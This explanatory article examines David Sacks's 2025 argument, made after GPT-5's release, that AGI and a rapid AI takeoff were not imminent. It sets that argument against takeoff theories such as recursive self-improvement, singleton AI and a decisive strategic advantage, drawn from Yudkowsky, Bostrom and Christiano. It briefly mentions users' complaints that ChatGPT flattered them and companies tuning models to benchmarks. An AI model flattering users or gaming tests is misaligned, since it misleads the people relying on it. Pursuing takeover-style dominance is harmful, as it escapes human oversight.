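# David Sacks's 2025 case that artificial general intelligence was not imminent

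## David Sacks, GPT-5 and the argument over AGI in the summer of 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, the newest of the AI models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Within days David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, wrote that events had refuted a well-known forecast that one company's AI would start to improve itself, leave every rival behind and soon far exceed human ability. He did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent. In its plainest sense, AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but people who argued over whether it was near often meant different things by the term, so the dispute that followed was partly about the models and partly about definitions.

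### Sacks and his office

Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* describes Sacks as a venture capitalist, a former chief operating officer of PayPal and a co-host of the influential podcast *All-In*. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies. He raised money for Trump among technology donors and hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home in June 2024, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Trump, then president-elect, named him AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024, and he began work around the inauguration in January.

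"Czar" is an informal title. Legally, Sacks was a special government employee. FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statues*, a federal labour agency's reprint of the law, defines this as a person whom the government takes on for temporary duties, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365. The limit applies to days worked, so a part-time employee can hold such a post for well over a year. A special government employee may also keep a private job and draw private pay for time spent on government work, which regular employees may not do.

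Sacks accordingly stayed on as a general partner at Craft Ventures. In All-In's *Trump's First 100 Days, Tariffs Impact Trade, AI Agents, Amazon Backs Down*, an episode of 2 May 2025, he said his government service took up about half his workdays. Half of the 260 weekdays in a year is 130, so that schedule would use up his entire 130-day limit. Eight members of Congress doubted that he was keeping to the limit. In a letter of 17 September 2025, which Senator Warren's office (2025) published, they calculated that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached day 130 on 25 July, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. They did not know how many days he had actually worked, and asked him for a count.

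Sacks was also criticized for his investments. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report by the broadcaster NPR, found that Sacks and his firm still held more than 400 stakes in technology companies with ties to AI. He had sold others, including those in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that affect his own holdings. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of positions at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His holdings are a reason to check what he claimed about AI, and much of it can be checked because it concerns models that the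 public can use.

The argument also mattered for policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a live event that *All-In* co-hosted, with Sacks on stage beside his fellow presenters. During his tenure the government loosened restrictions on shipping AI chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. An official who expected superhuman AI within two years would have had reason to weigh both decisions differently.

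Sacks left the post in March 2026. Nandita Bose reported for Reuters on 26 March that he was stepping down and had told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* cites a senior White House adviser who said that Sacks would keep his duties as czar. The two reports conflict, and Sacks's own statement is the better evidence. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory panel of outside experts with no decision-making power. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, notes that Trump's order of early 2025 had already envisaged that role for him. Only one of the first thirteen members was a university scientist. Most of the others had run large technology companies, and one, David Friedberg, was a co-host of *All-In*. In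 September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him on the fear that AI could harm people: "I think this is becoming a panic."

### The terms of the argument

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, as GPT-5 was in August 2025. OpenAI kept GPT-5 on its own computers and sold access to it. With an *open-weight model*, such as one in Meta's Llama series, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run the model themselves.

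People compare models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of scored tasks. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, described a simple one on All-In in May 2025. Box gives each model 500 documents and asks it to extract 40 pieces of information. The best model at the time, xAI's Grok 3, got about 90 per cent of them right. Levie thought this was too low for some industries, but said users could get around the problem by running the model several times or splitting the documents into smaller parts. Even a simple benchmark score therefore depends on how the tester uses the model.

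*Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs have been that far ahead of human players for years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also be that far ahead in physics, law and military planning.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is usually called rapid if it takes anywhere from days to a year or two, as it would if AI matched good researchers one January and far surpassed them by the next. Fortune (2025), in its account of Sacks's August post, uses "takeoff" a little differently, to mean a runaway process that ends in AGI. In the more common usage, takeoff starts at about that point. The difference matters because, in the common usage, a world without AGI has not yet reached the stage at which takeoff is supposed to happen.

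Most accounts of a rapid takeoff rely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. A hypothetical example shows why the speed is hard to predict. Suppose an AI system takes a year to build a better successor, the successor takes six months to build the next one, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … years, which never exceeds two, however many generations there are. But if the research problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better, every generation takes a full year, ten of them take ten years, and there is no rapid takeoff even though the AI keeps improving itself. The argument is therefore about whether the time per generation shrinks, and by how much.

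### Two definitions of AGI

AGI is the least settled of these terms. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) traces it to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud and then to Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, computer scientists who popularised it in the early 2000s. Voss says they meant a system able to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

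An AI system might write software, keep accounts and draft contracts better than professionals do, but be unable to learn a new trade over several months as an apprentice would. It would not be AGI by Voss's definition, because it lacks a required ability, but it may well be by the charter's, provided that the tasks it does well make up most paid work. Two forecasters using these definitions could agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2027, yet one could say AGI was two years away while the other saw no sign of it.

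The charter's test is harder than Voss's in two respects, though. It requires AI to outperform people, while Voss requires only competence, and it covers economically valuable physical work such as nursing and plumbing. A system that could do any desk job passably but no physical job would meet Voss's test and might fail the charter's. Goldman mentions a third test, stricter than Voss's in every respect, in which AI has to equal any human expert at all tasks.

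OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. Its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes systems generally smarter than humans and treats the first AGI as one point on a continuum, which makes it doubtful that anyone could date its arrival even afterwards. The date still mattered financially, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause.

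### What Sacks had said before

Sacks had not always treated AGI as distant or harmless. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's nightmare*, quotes posts on X in which he supported faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's stated mission to create AGI. "To the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern," he wrote. Goldman says the posts were "reportedly" deleted, qualifies their wording with "apparently", and does not date them. Craft Ventures had invested in OpenAI's competitor xAI by December 2024, so Sacks was not a neutral observer of OpenAI.

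If the quotation is accurate, it is consistent with what he said in August 2025, since a person can think AGI is both dangerous and far away. It fits less well with his later habit of calling people who warn of catastrophe from AI "doomers", because he had once held a milder form of their worry. The worry did not lead him to support regulation. When President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Sacks lamented the end of a "completely free and unregulated market for software development".

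Sacks made his other statement in the *All-In* episode of 2 May 2025, after his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya said that companies buying AI had reached the "trough of disillusionment". Sacks disagreed and said he did not think the technology was even near its peak. He said that the algorithms, the chips and the data centres were all improving exponentially, each by a factor of three to four a year. He rounded this to ten times every two years, or a hundred times in four. Multiplying the gains in all three gave him "a million x increase" by about the end of Trump's term in January 2029. All-In listed the segment under the title "1,000,000X'ing AI".

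The arithmetic is correct for the rounded figures, but the result is very sensitive to the rounding. Threefold annual growth compounds to 81-fold over four years, and fourfold growth to 256-fold. Cubing those figures to combine the three factors gives a range from about 530,000 to about 17 million. The data centres are perhaps the weakest of the three factors. Sacks spoke of sites growing from 100 megawatts to 300, with five or ten gigawatts possible in the next several years. That is 50 to 100 times the starting figure, but the industry had already reached 300 megawatts, and growth from there is only 17- to 33-fold.

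Even a full million-fold increase in inputs such as chips and data centres would not make the models a million times as capable. Sacks said that some of the gain would go into lower prices and some into the amount of computing available to the economy, with the rest raising the ceiling on performance. If every tenfold increase in inputs produced one equal step in ability, a million-fold increase would produce six steps, but his calculation does not show how large each step would be. Several companies advancing at the same pace would fit both his forecast in May and his view in August that no company was pulling far ahead. His emphasis did change. In May he complained that people underrated the coming impact because "they don't understand exponential progress", and three months later he was stressing competition among companies whose best models performed about equally well.

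### The mood before GPT-5, and the launch

Sacks's optimism in May was ordinary for the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI." Musk had said it might come in 2025 or 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic and dislikes the term AGI, thought that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave it three to five years in April. These forecasts did not all refer to the same thing, and the people making them had a stake in the subject. Talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, as Goldman notes in the 2025 article. Still, the forecasts set the expectations for GPT-5. It was the successor in name to GPT-4, in which Microsoft had claimed to see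 "sparks" of AGI two years earlier.

The launch on 7 August disappointed many who had hoped for a leap of the same kind. Goldman describes GPT-5 as a set of incremental improvements inside a routing architecture, in which one component decides which of several underlying models should answer a question. Goertzel, one of the three who had popularised the term AGI, found GPT-5 impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it lacked understanding, grounded experience and the ability to keep learning. Altman was by then calling AGI "not a super-useful term", and Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Some investors and executives welcomed the change of tone. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspected that Altman was playing the term down to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. Steven Adler,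 a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that some companies were still explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human. Sacks was among those who found the news reassuring, and in the post that Fortune reported on 11 August he called the state of AI "Goldilocks".

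## Sacks's argument in his own terms

Sacks made his case in a post on X on 9 August 2025, on the *All-In* podcast later that month, and in an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 3 November. His core argument stayed the same. The post has the fullest list of evidence, the podcast adds a discussion of GPT-5, and the interview has his most detailed reply to the idea that AI could take over AI research.

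### The post of 9 August

Sacks titled his post "A best case scenario for AI?" and opened it with the sentence "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant forecasts that the leading AI would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly reach "a godlike superintelligence". Marginal Revolution, a blog that the economist Tyler Cowen co-writes, reprints the post in full in the entry *David Sacks is correct*.

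Sacks thought the opposite of a rapid take-off was happening. The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". Companies kept leapfrogging one another with each new release, and he argued that this "shouldn't be possible" once one of them had begun a rapid take-off. Models were also growing more specialised, in areas such as coding, maths and personality, whereas forecasters had predicted that a single model would become all-knowing.

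Sacks did not name GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two days before his post. He referred only to "the latest releases of AI models", which he did not treat as a disappointment. He saw strong improvement in quality, usability and price across the top companies and called it great engineering. He added, "Oppenheimer has left the building," meaning that comparisons with the atomic bomb no longer fitted.

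Sacks hedged twice about the future. He wrote, "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," and near the end he said that nothing guaranteed that capabilities would stay so widely spread, because the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom was over. He did not hedge his verdict on the doomers, which he gave in the past tense.

Sacks also made an argument in the post that does not depend on the race. AI models, he wrote, were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", that is, the goal a system works towards. He argued that someone had to give the model context, prompt it heavily, check its output and repeat until the result was valuable to a business. He concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself." Against this, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cited a survey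 by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that showed a 140 per cent jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". However, one month of layoffs is weak evidence, and "technological updates" could include much besides AI.

### GPT-5 on the podcast

Sacks brought GPT-5 into his argument in a late-August episode of All-In, *AI Bubble Pops, Zuck Freezes Hiring, Newsom's 2028 Surge, Russia/Ukraine Endgame*. He was absent from an earlier episode on "OpenAI's GPT-5 Flop", so nothing said there is his. The late-August transcript is machine-generated and identifies speakers only by number, but the host addresses Sacks by name just before the relevant remarks.

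Sacks thought AI stocks had fallen by about 10 per cent that week. The host blamed a hiring freeze at Meta, Altman's remark that investors were overexcited, and an MIT study reporting that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots never reached production. Sacks called the fall a healthy correction in a boom that would continue.

Sacks considered this healthy because expectations had gone wrong in 2023. After ChatGPT launched, the dominant narrative was that AGI was "two to three years away". He said people defined the term differently but had in mind a superintelligence that could do everything. Utopians and doomers both drew on this belief. In his view, it also led to forecasts that half of all knowledge workers would soon lose their jobs, and to a political backlash that included a thousand AI bills in state legislatures and California's SB 1047, which would have put heavy new regulation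 on AI.

Sacks then stated his test most clearly. In a rapid takeoff, he said, the top one or two models would be "increasing the distance" between themselves and the rest. Instead, performance was clustering, and progress looked "more evolutionary rather than revolutionary". This had become clear to him around the launch of GPT-5. Many people had expected a huge breakthrough, and Altman had encouraged them by posting a picture of the Death Star, but the reviews were mixed. Sacks said that GPT-5 "fell short of these lofty expectations", though he did not claim it was no better than its predecessors. He said people could now see that there was no loop of recursive self-improvement. AI was "a more normal technology race", and investors and policymakers could apply "a more normal logic" to it.

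His co-host Palihapitiya added that recent models had not clearly outperformed the previous generation on the big benchmarks, which worried him all the more because companies tend to overfit, or tune their models to the tests. Sacks agreed and went on to his next piece of evidence. But overfitting makes the clustering of scores less informative, since models tuned to the same tests can score similarly even when they differ a good deal in ordinary use.

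Sacks described two kinds of specialisation. Models differed in manner, with Grok blunter than ChatGPT, which users complained flattered them. They also differed in skill, with Google ahead in video and Anthropic in coding. Sacks thought this was evidence against one all-powerful model, and it is evidence against a model that leads in everything. It is weaker evidence against self-improvement, because much of AI research is programming, so a company that specialises in coding is specialising in one of the skills that a self-improving system would need most.

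### The November interview

a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates the interview to 3 November. By then, Altman had said he expected to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Erik Torenberg, a partner at a16z, asked Sacks what he thought of that and of forecasts that AGI was two years away. Sacks's answer is in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), a machine transcript of the interview's re-release.

Sacks began by saying he sensed that people in Silicon Valley were pulling back from what he called the "imminent AGI narrative". His example was Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just said that AGI was at least a decade away. Karpathy saw limits to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and did not think that people mainly learn that way. Sacks took this as good news, because people and AI would then be good at different things. He said that intelligence has many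 dimensions and that AI was advancing along only some of them.

Sacks had used "Goldilocks" in August to describe the state of competition, but he now used it for a middle position between two stories that he accused the press of telling at once, one about a superintelligence beyond human control and the other about an investment bubble with no substance. He also borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's phrase that AI is "polytheistic, not monotheistic", meaning that there were many limited systems, each good at something, and no all-knowing one. He again qualified his claim, saying that AI was not on the track of recursive self-improvement "just yet".

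Sacks said that if someone asks a model what business would make a billion dollars, the answer will be useless. The model needs a specific question and relevant data, and usually several attempts. He acknowledged that this might be about to change, since the industry was "at the outset of agents", systems that take an objective and carry out a series of tasks to reach it. He guessed that agents too would do best with narrow jobs. An agent told only to sell a company's product would probably fail, but a sales representative could give it specific tasks. He expected AI to complement human workers "for a long time", though he doubted that anyone could predict what would happen beyond five or ten years.

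Sacks's most original argument in the interview concerns automated researchers. In the scenario he was disputing, models get smarter until a company can build a virtual AI researcher. The company then runs a million copies of it, and their combined work brings on the singularity, the point at which AI begins runaway self-improvement. Sacks found a "sleight of hand" in the term "virtual AI researcher". A human researcher does the whole job, which includes choosing the objective and changing course when an idea fails. Sacks suspected that an AI that could do all of this might already have to be AGI. If so, a company would need AGI to build the researcher that was supposed to produce it. He was "a little bit skeptical" of Altman's date, and said that people would find out in three years.

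This is a good argument against treating the automated researcher as an easy step toward AGI, but it has two gaps. First, takeoff in the usual sense begins at about human level, so even if Sacks is right about the order, AGI could still arrive by another route and then speed up research. Second, AI can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. Sacks expected AI to become better than people at parts of the job, as a tool used by human researchers, and how much that speeds up research depends on how large those parts are.

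### The argument step by step

Put together, the three texts give the following argument.

1. In a rapid takeoff, the leading model improves itself, and each improvement speeds up the next.
2. Its lead over the other models therefore grows.
3. In 2025 no model's lead was growing. Scores clustered, companies leapfrogged one another and models specialised.
4. So no rapid takeoff was under way. There was no loop of self-improvement, and AI was a more normal technology race.
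5. The doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff.
6. So events had proved them wrong.
7. Models did not set their own goals, and people had to prompt them and check their work.
8. So AGI was overhyped, and so were the job losses that people expected from it.

An example shows why step 2 is plausible. Suppose one company is six months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. In the next six months it does what would once have taken a year, while its nearest rival does six months' work. Its lead grows from six months' worth of research to twelve. A rival falling behind like this has little chance of releasing the best model a few months later, which is why Sacks put so much weight on leapfrogging. How far the premise can be trusted depends on whether the same holds if rivals can copy the leader or soon get the same speed-up.

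Steps 4, 6 and 8 are different conclusions, and Sacks moved between them freely. The easiest to accept is that no takeoff was happening in August 2025, since few people thought AI had even reached human level.

Whether events had refuted the predictions depends on their dates. The absence of a takeoff in 2025 does not refute a forecast of one in 2027. Sacks himself said that throughout 2023 people had thought AGI was two to three years away. A three-year forecast made at the end of 2023 ran to the end of 2026, so some of those forecasts had more than a year left when he called them wrong.

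Calling AGI overhyped is a judgement about expectations and does not imply a date for its arrival. Someone could believe that companies oversold AGI in 2025 and still expect it by 2030. The opinion was also common that summer. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of modern AI, used the same word. Sacks gave no date of his own in these three texts, and came closest when he cited with approval Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

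### Why he welcomed a close race

Most of the August post argues that the situation was good. "We have 5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models," Sacks wrote, and he thought this competition would get the best out of each company and help the United States beat China. Lichtenberg noted that Sacks did not name the five, and listed eight candidates. On the podcast Sacks mentioned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI's Grok, and the post praises Meta for its open models, so Meta was probably the fifth.

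His other reason was political. The most likely dystopia, he wrote, was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He was thinking of the Twitter Files, internal company documents that in his view showed officials and social media companies working together to censor Americans. Such an arrangement is harder to set up with several strong companies. In the November interview he said that the biggest risk of AI was a future like George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. As AI became the main way of getting information, he said, people in power could use it to rewrite history, and an assistant that knew everything about its user would be ideal for surveillance.

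His two examples were Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of a Black George Washington, and laws against "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado, Illinois and California. As Sacks described them, these laws make a developer liable when a model's output disadvantages a protected group, even if the output is true and another business made the decision. He saw no way for developers to comply except by building models that withheld or distorted some answers.

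This fear explains why the takeoff forecasts mattered so much to him. If one AI is about to pull far ahead of all the others, it makes sense for a government to restrict who may build it. Sacks said that Biden's staff had accepted this reasoning and wanted only two or three companies to have the technology, and Andreessen said that officials had told him they would ban open source. Both men opposed that administration's AI policy, so their account is partisan, but the argument does not depend on it. If no takeoff is coming, such restrictions create the concentration of power that Sacks feared without protecting anyone. If a takeoff is possible but unlikely, that concentration is still a harm to weigh against the protection.

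Sacks based his case for competition on a narrow gap between countries as well as between companies. According to him, the people who wanted to restrict AI had assumed that China was too far behind for a slowdown in the United States to matter. He thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek began to undermine this assumption in the first weeks of Trump's term, when it launched a model that showed how close China was.

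The last part of Sacks's case concerned open-weight models, which he calls open source. He wrote that they offered "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". Taken literally, that is between four and nine times as much capability per dollar. He gave no source for the figures, and capability can't be divided so simply, since a model that can do 85 per cent of a firm's tasks is no use for the other 15. But he claimed only that many customers would accept the trade for cost, control and customisation, which is easy to believe for routine work.

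By November Sacks also saw open models as insurance. He worried that AI might end in a monopoly or duopoly, as internet search had, and open models would always give users an alternative they could run on their own machines. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* had used search as a more hopeful example, because Google entered the market after others seemed to have won it and still beat them. Sacks admitted that the best open models were Chinese. He suggested that openness suited a country that was catching up, because outside developers would help improve the models, and one that sold hardware, because cheap software makes hardware more attractive. He wanted to encourage more American open models in response.

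### Srinivasan's limits on AI

Sacks took some of his best lines from Srinivasan, whose essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* gives the reasoning behind them. Srinivasan observes that many groups have built models of similar ability, so he expects a balance of power among combinations of people and AI rather than the single AI that others fear will turn everyone into paperclips.

His other main idea is that AI works "middle-to-middle". A person decides what to do and explains it, AI does the work, and a person checks the result. Suppose a job takes ten hours: two to explain, six to do and two to check. If AI cuts the six hours to nothing, the job still takes four, and the worker is two and a half times as fast. A better model cannot improve on that unless it also shortens the explaining or the checking. The same limit would apply to AI research for as long as people have to choose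 the experiments and judge the results. This makes it a stronger reply to the takeoff story than any argument about benchmark scores. The reply would fail if AI could be trusted to decide what to do and check the results as well.

Srinivasan thinks AI is most useful where its output is easy to check. Anyone can see at a glance whether a picture is right, but checking long code or text takes time and effort. He also says AI provably cannot solve chaotic or cryptographic equations. This is his weakest point, because chaos limits human forecasters too and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are unbreakable. He grants that someone may overcome all these limits.

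### Cowen's slow economy

Cowen reprinted the August post under the heading "David Sacks is correct". He wrote that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but took it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Unlike Sacks, he thought that AGI had already arrived, but he agreed that nothing explosive would follow. In April 2025 he had called OpenAI's earlier model o3 "AGI, seriously", a claim that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025).

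The economic argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) begins with the cost disease that William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, wages rise everywhere, including in work such as teaching that takes as many hours as it ever did. The slow sectors become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of the economy. Many of them are run or subsidised by government, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. If AI doubled output in half of the economy and did nothing for the other half, total output would rise by 50 per cent. The next doubling would matter less, because the fast half would have become cheaper and would make up a smaller share of spending.

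In July 2025 Cowen told The Economist that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind", a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a later talk in which he argued that, because of human bottlenecks, AI would raise annual growth only from about 2 per cent to about 2.5. After ten years that would leave the economy some 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. This is a reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could become superhuman at research, which a few companies can pursue in their own data centres without waiting for schools and hospitals to change.

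### Krishnan's stronger claim

Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks at the White House, went further than Sacks. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and said he would explain separately. In a critical reply, *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, Mowshowitz (2025) quotes the post and remarks that GPT-5 was the only reason anyone had heard so far for this claim.

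A defender of Krishnan could argue that OpenAI had more money and experience than almost any of its rivals, more than two years since GPT-4 to make progress, and a strong incentive to make its next numbered model impressive. If it could manage only an incremental improvement, it probably did not have AGI nearly ready. That is a fair reason to lower the odds of AGI within a year, but it has little bearing on the odds within five. Even for one year, "proven" is too strong a word for evidence from a single product.

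### AI as normal technology

Sacks's phrase "a more normal technology race" recalls *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also reject a fast takeoff, but they would not accept his evidence against it. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they noted that interest in their work had surged after GPT-5 and told new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They expect slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because society takes a long time to absorb even rapid advances. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view.

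Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of steps between a more capable model and an effect on the world. A company has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, each at its own speed. GPT-5 illustrates this. OpenAI had already offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, for nearly a year. Yet fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users used one on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Narayanan cites in an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began routing questions to reasoning models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count GPT-5 as a success, in a year when companies were turning from building models to building products.

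Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but their case does not depend on that. They argue that even an AI that improved its own design would run into external obstacles that no redesign could remove. They also do not expect a distinct moment when AGI arrives. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no particular level of capability marks AGI and that reaching it would have no immediate effect on the world.

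If one company opened a large and growing lead, Sacks would lose his main evidence, because he had named a widening gap as the sign of a takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor could still hold their position if few hospitals, courts and factories had changed the way they worked.

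## What those he called doomers had predicted

Sacks summarized the doomer story as one AI improving itself and leaving the others far behind. That is a fair account of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008, but it fits most later forecasts less well. In the years before GPT-5, people who took the idea of a takeoff seriously disagreed about how fast it would be and how many projects would be close to the lead when it started, and hardly any of them expected it by 2025.

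### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to the reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued mainly about the likelihood of a very sudden takeoff, which they nicknamed "FOOM", and debated it again on stage in June 2011.

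People have improved their tools and knowledge for thousands of years, but they can't redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to edit its own code would be capable of recursive self-improvement. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, he argued that this process was unlikely to run at a moderate pace. If each improvement makes possible, on average, 1.1 more of the same size, the improvements multiply, and because the AI works at computer speed, the whole process might take weeks or hours. If each makes possible only 0.9 more, the process stops after about ten improvements. Slow, steady progress would require an average very close to one throughout, and Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that AI would follow an "exactly right law of diminishing returns".

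One reader of the post objected that if Yudkowsky could not put numbers on the returns, he also could not rule out a six-month takeoff. Another reader thought an AI might have to be able to rewrite an AI textbook before it could take off, which could give people years or decades of warning.

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to happen inside a single project. One of his contributions to his debate with Hanson, which MIRI published as a book, is titled "Singletons Rule OK". A singleton is a single agency that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. Hanson thought this outcome very unlikely. He saw intelligence as just a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate skills, so "there's no one place to improve it". Innovations come from all over the economy, and he could see no plausible way for one project to improve much faster than everyone else combined. Brundage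 (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes this from a 2014 post by Hanson. Sacks took a similar view in 2025.

### Bostrom's three speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary of his chapter on takeoff, lists his three possible speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

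Bostrom reasoned from the formula dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (O, for "optimisation power") divided by how strongly the system resists improvement (R, for "recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from human developers. As the system improves, it does more of the work itself, until it contributes more than all the people do, a point he calls the crossover.

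In one of Bostrom's examples, human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom meant this only as an illustration, and it depends on his assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. An observer a year before the crossover would have seen capability doubling at an ordinary pace. They could have said correctly that no takeoff was under way, but they would have been badly wrong to expect the same pace over the next three years. A real AI would take over research gradually, so some acceleration should be visible before the crossover, but it could be small.

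Bostrom thought the number of leading projects would depend on the speed of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, two projects are very unlikely to go through it at the same time, and the first might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it together, and none would get far enough ahead to dominate. At moderate speeds, he thought, either could happen. Sacks's description therefore clearly fits only the fastest of Bostrom's takeoffs.

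Bostrom was too vague about dates for anything that happened by August 2025 to contradict him. Brundage quotes his summary of expert opinion, in which human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later.

Bostrom's argument for a fairly quick takeoff had critics before GPT-5. Grace thought it failed, mainly because he had not shown that AI would soon supply most of the effort to improve itself. She considered what would happen if Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its time, far too little to start a chain reaction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suspected that growing complexity might limit intelligence, however much computing power and knowledge a machine had. Ten years later Bengio recommended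 *AI 2027*, a forecast of a very quick takeoff, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball.

### Christiano's crowded takeoff

By the late 2010s, many people in the field no longer believed that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) wrote that he had several times heard people call "the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" very unrealistic. The most influential alternative came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a breakthrough within a small group less likely than a continuous acceleration spread much more widely.

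Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, several times faster than usual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would itself change the world. Powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

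Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are similar, but only people can build nuclear reactors. If the last AI before AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use and AGI would come as a shock. Christiano answered that evolution had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

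Yudkowsky replied in an online conversation in September 2021, one of several that MIRI published. (*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* briefly describes both positions.) He agreed that weaker systems would come first but thought they might hardly matter. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but still produced very little power. He expected economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

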